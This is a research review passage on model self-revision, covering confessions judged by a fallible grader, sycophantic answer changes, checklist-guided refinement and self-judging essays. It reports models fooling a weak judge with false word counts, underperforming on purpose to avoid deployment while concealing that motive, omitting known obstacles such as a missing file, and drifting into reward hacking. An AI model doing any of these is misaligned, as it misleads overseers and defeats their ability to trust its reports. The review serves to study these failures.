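The judge that scores confessions can make mistakes, so a model might learn to deceive it too. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, argue that honesty is usually the easier way to earn the reward. They imagine a hard programming task where a model has a 10% chance of solving the problem and a 50% chance of fooling the tests, so cheating has the higher expected reward. When the model writes its confession, a false denial might also fool the judge half the time. But the model can easily show how it cheated, and if the judge accepts that evidence more than half the time, confessing has a higher expected reward than denying.

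OpenAI tested the idea by training a model with a deliberately weak judge that graded both its answers and its confessions. The tasks involved sentence lengths, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned tricks such as the false word counts in the chef's letter, and the judge became worse at spotting failed answers. But the confessions became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly all its failures.

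This is encouraging, but sentence length is a favourable case, because even a judge that counts badly can check one sentence after the model has pointed to it. A denial is harder to check, because the judge has to search the whole answer for a fault the model has not mentioned. If the judge nearly always accepts denials, the argument for honesty no longer works. This could happen on tasks where the judge cannot tell a good answer from a bad one.

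Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a somewhat improved version of the training. When the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to say that it had failed an objective, rather than that it was unsure, as it had often said before. Confessions seemed to get worse on one test, in which the model was told that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50% and so had a reason to fail on purpose. The model admitted to submitting wrong answers but often did not say that it was trying to stay below the threshold. Barak and colleagues regard most of these cases as borderline, but the motive may be the most important thing for a developer to learn.

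Confessions, like critiques with no revision afterwards, reveal faults without fixing them, and their main use is to alert developers. OpenAI found that almost all the violations that confessions missed came from real confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model did not realise it had made a mistake. A confession may also leave out a problem that nobody thought to ask about. In many of Barak and colleagues' tests, the confession gave a monitor less information than the model's written reasoning did.

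Newer models can still leave out problems they know about. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in November 2026. They performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that in two tests they more often failed to mention a known obstacle to their work, such as a missing file (relayed in Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

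## When revision improves an answer and when it makes it worse

For questions with a right answer, three numbers determine whether revision pays. Let $A$ be the share of drafts that are right, $g$ the share of wrong drafts that revision repairs, and $b$ the share of right drafts that it spoils. Accuracy after revision is

$$A' = A + g(1-A) - bA.$$

Revision leaves accuracy unchanged when $g(1-A) = bA$, or $g/b = A/(1-A)$, where $A$ is the share of drafts that are right, $g$ is the share of wrong drafts the model repairs, and $b$ is the share of right drafts it spoils. If half the drafts are right, $g$ must equal $b$. At $A = 0.9$, $g$ must be nine times $b$. Out of 1,000 drafts, 900 are then right and 100 are wrong, so a model that spoils 2% of the right ones loses 18 answers and must repair 18% of the wrong ones to make up for them.

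Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, counted these changes for 29 open models. Three of the results show how much the effect of revision depends on the starting point.

| Model and task | Right drafts | Wrong drafts repaired | Right drafts spoiled | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, school mathematics | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | +25.5 points |
| Llama-3.1-70B, yes/no reading questions | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | −1.1 points |
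| Olmo-3.1-32B, yes/no reading questions | 85.8% | 20.7% | 1.4% | +1.7 points |

The two Llama models corrected the same share of their wrong drafts. The larger one made a much smaller share of its right drafts wrong, but still lost accuracy because so many of its drafts were right to begin with. Olmo corrected a smaller share of its wrong drafts but gained accuracy because it rarely changed a right answer.

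Across all the models, revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 tests on the reading questions, 10 of 28 on school mathematics and 9 of 26 on causal reasoning. Wording mattered too. Zhang tried five instructions on the reading questions, from strongly discouraging a change of answer to strongly encouraging one. Average accuracy fell under all five, and it fell least under the neutral one. (Zhang could recheck only two of the 82 combinations of model and task against complete records, so single rows deserve some caution.)

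### The case against unaided revision

In 2023, Huang and colleagues made the best-known case against intrinsic self-correction. They chose three datasets on which earlier papers had reported large gains: 1,319 school mathematics problems (GSM8K), 1,221 multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge (CommonSenseQA) and 100 questions that require combining several facts (HotpotQA). The models answered, reviewed their answers and answered again, for up to two rounds, with no information about whether they were right. The table shows some of the accuracies in per cent.

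| Model and task | Draft | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, mathematics | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, everyday knowledge | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, mathematics | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, everyday knowledge | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| Llama-2, mathematics | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 |

No model finished above its starting accuracy on any dataset. GPT-3.5's drop to 38.1% is probably partly due to the prompt, which asked it to find problems with its answer, implying that there were some. The wrong options in that dataset also often look relevant, which makes it easy for a model to switch to one. Huang and colleagues tried more neutral prompts on GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2. Some of these reduced the losses, but none raised accuracy above its starting level.

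The earlier papers used the correct answers to decide when to stop, ending the loop once the model got a question right. This sets $b$ to zero, so accuracy cannot fall. With this stopping rule, GPT-3.5 went from 75.8% to 89.7% on everyday knowledge. The gain has little practical use, though, because it depends on already having the correct answers.

Revision also takes extra computation, which might improve answers more if used another way. One alternative is self-consistency, which samples several independent answers and takes the most common. Huang and colleagues compared this with multi-agent debate, in which copies of a model criticise each other's answers. On school mathematics, a single answer scored 76.7%, debate using nine answers scored 83.0%, and self-consistency with nine answers scored 88.2%. Debate apparently helped because it pooled several attempts. Huang and colleagues did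 not run the same comparison for one model revising alone.

They limited their conclusion to reasoning. They thought revision might still work for safety and style, because a model can often recognise that an answer is inappropriate even when it cannot find the mistake in a calculation.

### Giving up correct answers under questioning

Also in 2023, Sharma, Tong and colleagues reported in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* that AI assistants often give up correct answers when a user questions them. They traced this partly to human preference judgements that reward agreement, as *Not One Belief* (2026) recounts. Laban and colleagues found that just asking "are you sure?" changed 46% of answers, averaged over ten models and seven tasks, according to *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026). The question contains no information about the answer, so asking it is close to requesting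 unaided revision, except that it hints that the user has doubts.

In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) repeated the test on four newer models, using 200 mathematics and reasoning questions, and also tried a blunter challenge. The table shows the number of correct answers.

| Model | Draft | After "Are you sure?" | After "You are wrong!" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 174 | 166 |
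| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 67 | 114 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 132 | 49 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 73 | 79 | 77 |

When asked "Are you sure?", GPT-5.2 changed 72 of its 133 right answers to wrong ones ($b$ = 0.54) and corrected 6 of its 67 wrong answers ($g$ = 0.09). Claude Sonnet 4.5 held steady when asked the same question but gave up 93 right answers when flatly contradicted. The problem clearly persists in models newer than those of 2023, but a model's score depends heavily on which challenge is used.

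Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, found the same thing on a larger scale with 11 models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. On moral questions, a model's tendency to yield to an opposing opinion barely predicted its tendency to yield to a bare challenge. They compared each challenged answer with a repeat of the same conversation without the challenge, because models sometimes change their answers when simply asked again.

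On arithmetic, where good changes can be told from bad ones, two Claude models behaved very differently. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed numerical working in 15% of its second replies when it was not challenged. Under four of the six polite challenges, this rose to 70–91%, and about 85–94% of the replies with working ended on the correct side. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly switched sides without showing working. When the user stated an opposing opinion with fair confidence, Haiku abandoned correct answers more often than wrong ones. A single rate of changed answers would not distinguish Sonnet's corrections from Haiku's deference to the user.

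Recalculating doesn't help when the model lacks the necessary fact. *Not One Belief* tested conversational question answering and found that unsupported challenges turned correct answers into wrong ones, while neither challenges nor repeated questions corrected wrong answers.

### Revision with and without the marking scheme

*RefineBench* extends the question to essays and other long answers. Each of its 1,000 problems has a checklist of about ten yes-or-no items, which GPT-4.1 uses to grade the answers. An answer passes only if it satisfies every item. Each model has five turns, including the first draft. It gets no feedback in the unaided version, but is told which items it missed after each turn in the guided version.

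| Model | Draft passes | Fifth turn, unaided | Fifth turn, guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5% | 31.3% | 94.7% |
| GPT-5 | 27.5% | 29.1% | 79.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7% | 20.8% | 98.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1% | 7.9% | 91.4% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 1.8 points when it revised on its own and 65.2 with guidance. That gap exaggerates the value of ordinary feedback, because the guidance reveals the marking scheme. Suppose a checklist for a law essay includes discussing a particular exception. Telling the model that it left out the exception tells it to add exactly what the marker will look for. A user who could give such feedback would already know much of what a good answer contains.

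The strict pass mark also hides some progress, since an answer that improves from six to nine satisfied items out of ten still fails. Even so, most models stopped revising too early, around the third or fourth turn, when less than a third of their answers passed.

### Answers that are easy to check

Stav and colleagues looked for tasks where unaided revision ought to work. Their clearest case is a logic puzzle in which the model must set each variable to true or false to make a formula true. A solution is hard to find but easy to check by substituting the values into the formula. All five models improved. Mistral Large went from 34.6% to 65.0% and Claude Haiku 4.5 from 75.6% to 93.6%, and revision never turned more than 2.1% of all answers from right to wrong.

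Gains elsewhere were smaller and less consistent. On expert-level multiple-choice questions, every model improved by 1 to 7 points, but only two gains were statistically significant. In the word game Codenames, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns, and its score fell.

Two results on a general reasoning test, BIG-Bench Extra Hard, show why similar starting points can lead to different outcomes. DeepSeek V3.1 had 35.3% of the open-ended questions right at first. It repaired 21.8% of its wrong drafts and spoiled 6.8% of its right ones:

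$$0.353 + 0.218 \times 0.647 - 0.068 \times 0.353 = 0.470.$$

Claude Haiku 4.5 began with 35.0% of the multiple-choice questions right. It repaired 19.6% and spoiled 37.9%:

$$0.350 + 0.196 \times 0.650 - 0.379 \times 0.350 = 0.345.$$

The repair rates are close, and nearly all the difference comes from right answers that Haiku changed to wrong ones. The different questions in the two cases don't fully explain this, because Haiku also changed more right answers to wrong ones on the open-ended questions (about 24%, against DeepSeek's 7%), and DeepSeek changed only 8% on the multiple-choice questions.

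If 90% of DeepSeek's drafts had been right and it had repaired and spoiled them at the same rates, revision would have lowered its accuracy to about 86%. Gemini 3 Pro revised much more cautiously. It repaired only about 9% of its wrong drafts but spoiled just 0.5% of its right ones, so its accuracy on the open-ended questions rose from 80.9% to 82.3%.

Ease of checking seems to matter within the reasoning test as well. Stav and colleagues had two AI models rate how easy it was to verify answers to each type of question, and the types rated easier tended to gain more from revision (a correlation of 0.65).

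### Revision against a fresh attempt

Stav and colleagues did not test whether a second attempt from scratch would have done just as well. Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, made that comparison with five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. Two of their tasks had objective answers: matching a mathematical answer to the reasoning behind it, and working out the order of events. In ten combinations of model and task, revision did significantly better than a fresh attempt once and significantly worse once. (Their text says there were no significant gains, but their results include one, for Claude 3.5 on the order of events.)

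On a third task, predicting a reviewer's score from a film review, revision made all five models less accurate. The prompt, which asked whether the model agreed with the earlier score, caused part of the drop. When Tao and colleagues told the models to revise only if they found a specific error, the models changed fewer scores and lost less accuracy.

People given the same three tasks improved on all of them, and their average on the mathematical task rose from 83.0% to 88.0%. Both newer models did slightly worse on that task after revision, with GPT-5-mini falling from 96.8% to 96.4% and GPT-5.2 from 84.2% to 83.1%.

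Tao and colleagues then told the five models only whether each draft was right or wrong. Accuracy was 1.1 to 7.4 points higher than with unaided revision. Much of the gain came from leaving right answers alone, since the models kept at least 97% of them. When a draft was wrong, three options remained, so random guessing would have found the right answer a third of the time. Mistral Large and Llama-3.1-405B found it only about 17% of the time, while DeepSeek-R1 found it 41% of the time.

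Some revisions count as corrections even though the model hasn't changed its answer. If a draft runs out of space before giving a final answer, the scoring program marks it wrong, and a revision that states the answer clearly is then counted as a correction. In *The Calibration Floor*, Chen, Qu and Wang (2026) separated such cases from real changes of answer. Where unreadable drafts were common, changes in readability affected accuracy more than changes in content. Two much larger models gained up to 27.5 points with no net contribution from content, although that part of the study was small. The 25.5-point gain that Zhang reports for Llama-3.1-8B may also come partly from readability, since 17.4% is a very low starting score for that model on school mathematics.

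*Refining Over Resampling* (2026), however, describes a method in which an explicit critique improved results in most settings, and few right answers became wrong. The benefit was clearest for a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, whose score on one set of mathematics problems rose from 55.6% to 58.0% with the critique. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, reports that almost every new system it covers instead bases its critiques on an outside signal, such as the result of running code.

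### When the author is also the judge

An essay has no single right answer, so the formula does not apply. The revision loop relies only on a judge's opinion, and the judge is often the model that wrote the essay. Repeated revision then pushes the text towards whatever that model scores highly. Any flaw that the model does not recognise remains after every round, and mannerisms that it overrates can build up.

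*Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tested six models on translation, constrained writing and mathematics, and found that all six overrated their own output. Revision made the text more fluent but also increased this self-bias. The bias was smaller in larger models and when models received accurate outside feedback.

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) compared a model's scores with human ratings as essays went through repeated edits. The model's scores rose without a matching rise in the human ratings. This is reward hacking, in which a score improves but the quality it is supposed to measure does not. It happened without any training, because the model kept revising towards a score. Its severity depended on the model's size and on whether the writer and the judge saw the same conversation history.

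Later work gives qualified support for using a different judge. Tayal and colleagues conclude from their survey that revision suffers when the critic shares the writer's blind spots, especially in smaller models, and that a separately trained critic can help. But Tao and colleagues found that revising after seeing another model's answer helped only when the other model was stronger, and only in the first round. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 made different errors on about 30% of the questions, but that difference was not enough to make revision help.

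Bell and colleagues trained Reflect-Reasoning with GPT models as judges and evaluated it with Claude Opus 4.8, so that it could not score well merely by suiting the judges used in training. Human readers also preferred its answers, though by a smaller margin than Claude did. These comparisons covered only finished answers, so they do not show whether a judge's scores would still drift away from human ratings over many rounds of revision, as they did in Pan and colleagues' study.

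### What a written principle might add

A model given a written principle knows what counts as a fault, but it still has to work out whether its draft contains one. *RefineBench* roughly reproduced this situation in one test by showing models the whole checklist before revision without saying which items they had missed. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 29.5% to 75.8%, and Llama-3.1-70B's from 4.7% to 48.2%. Each gain was about 70% as large as the one the same model made when told which items it had missed.

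This suggests that a written principle supplies part of what unaided revision lacks, though the checklists were far more specific than most principles. An item written for one law question gives a model much more detail about the answer than a general instruction to avoid harm does. A principle would probably also help only with the faults it names, since models given half of a checklist fixed those items and still struggled with the rest. It cannot supply a missing fact, and a principle that only asks for accuracy does little to help a model find a wrong step.

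The gain might also have come from better instructions rather than revision. The models had not seen the checklist when they wrote their drafts, and Huang and colleagues raised the same objection to one of Self-Refine's results. Two other findings suggest that revision can help even when the model already had the principles while drafting. Reflect-Reasoning beat models that had the same principles in their system prompts, and in *Teaching Claude Why* the training data worked far better with the final review and rewrite, although Claude had already used the constitution, as instructed, to write the answers. Both findings concern how well models follow principles, and neither study tested whether revision made the answers more factually accurate.
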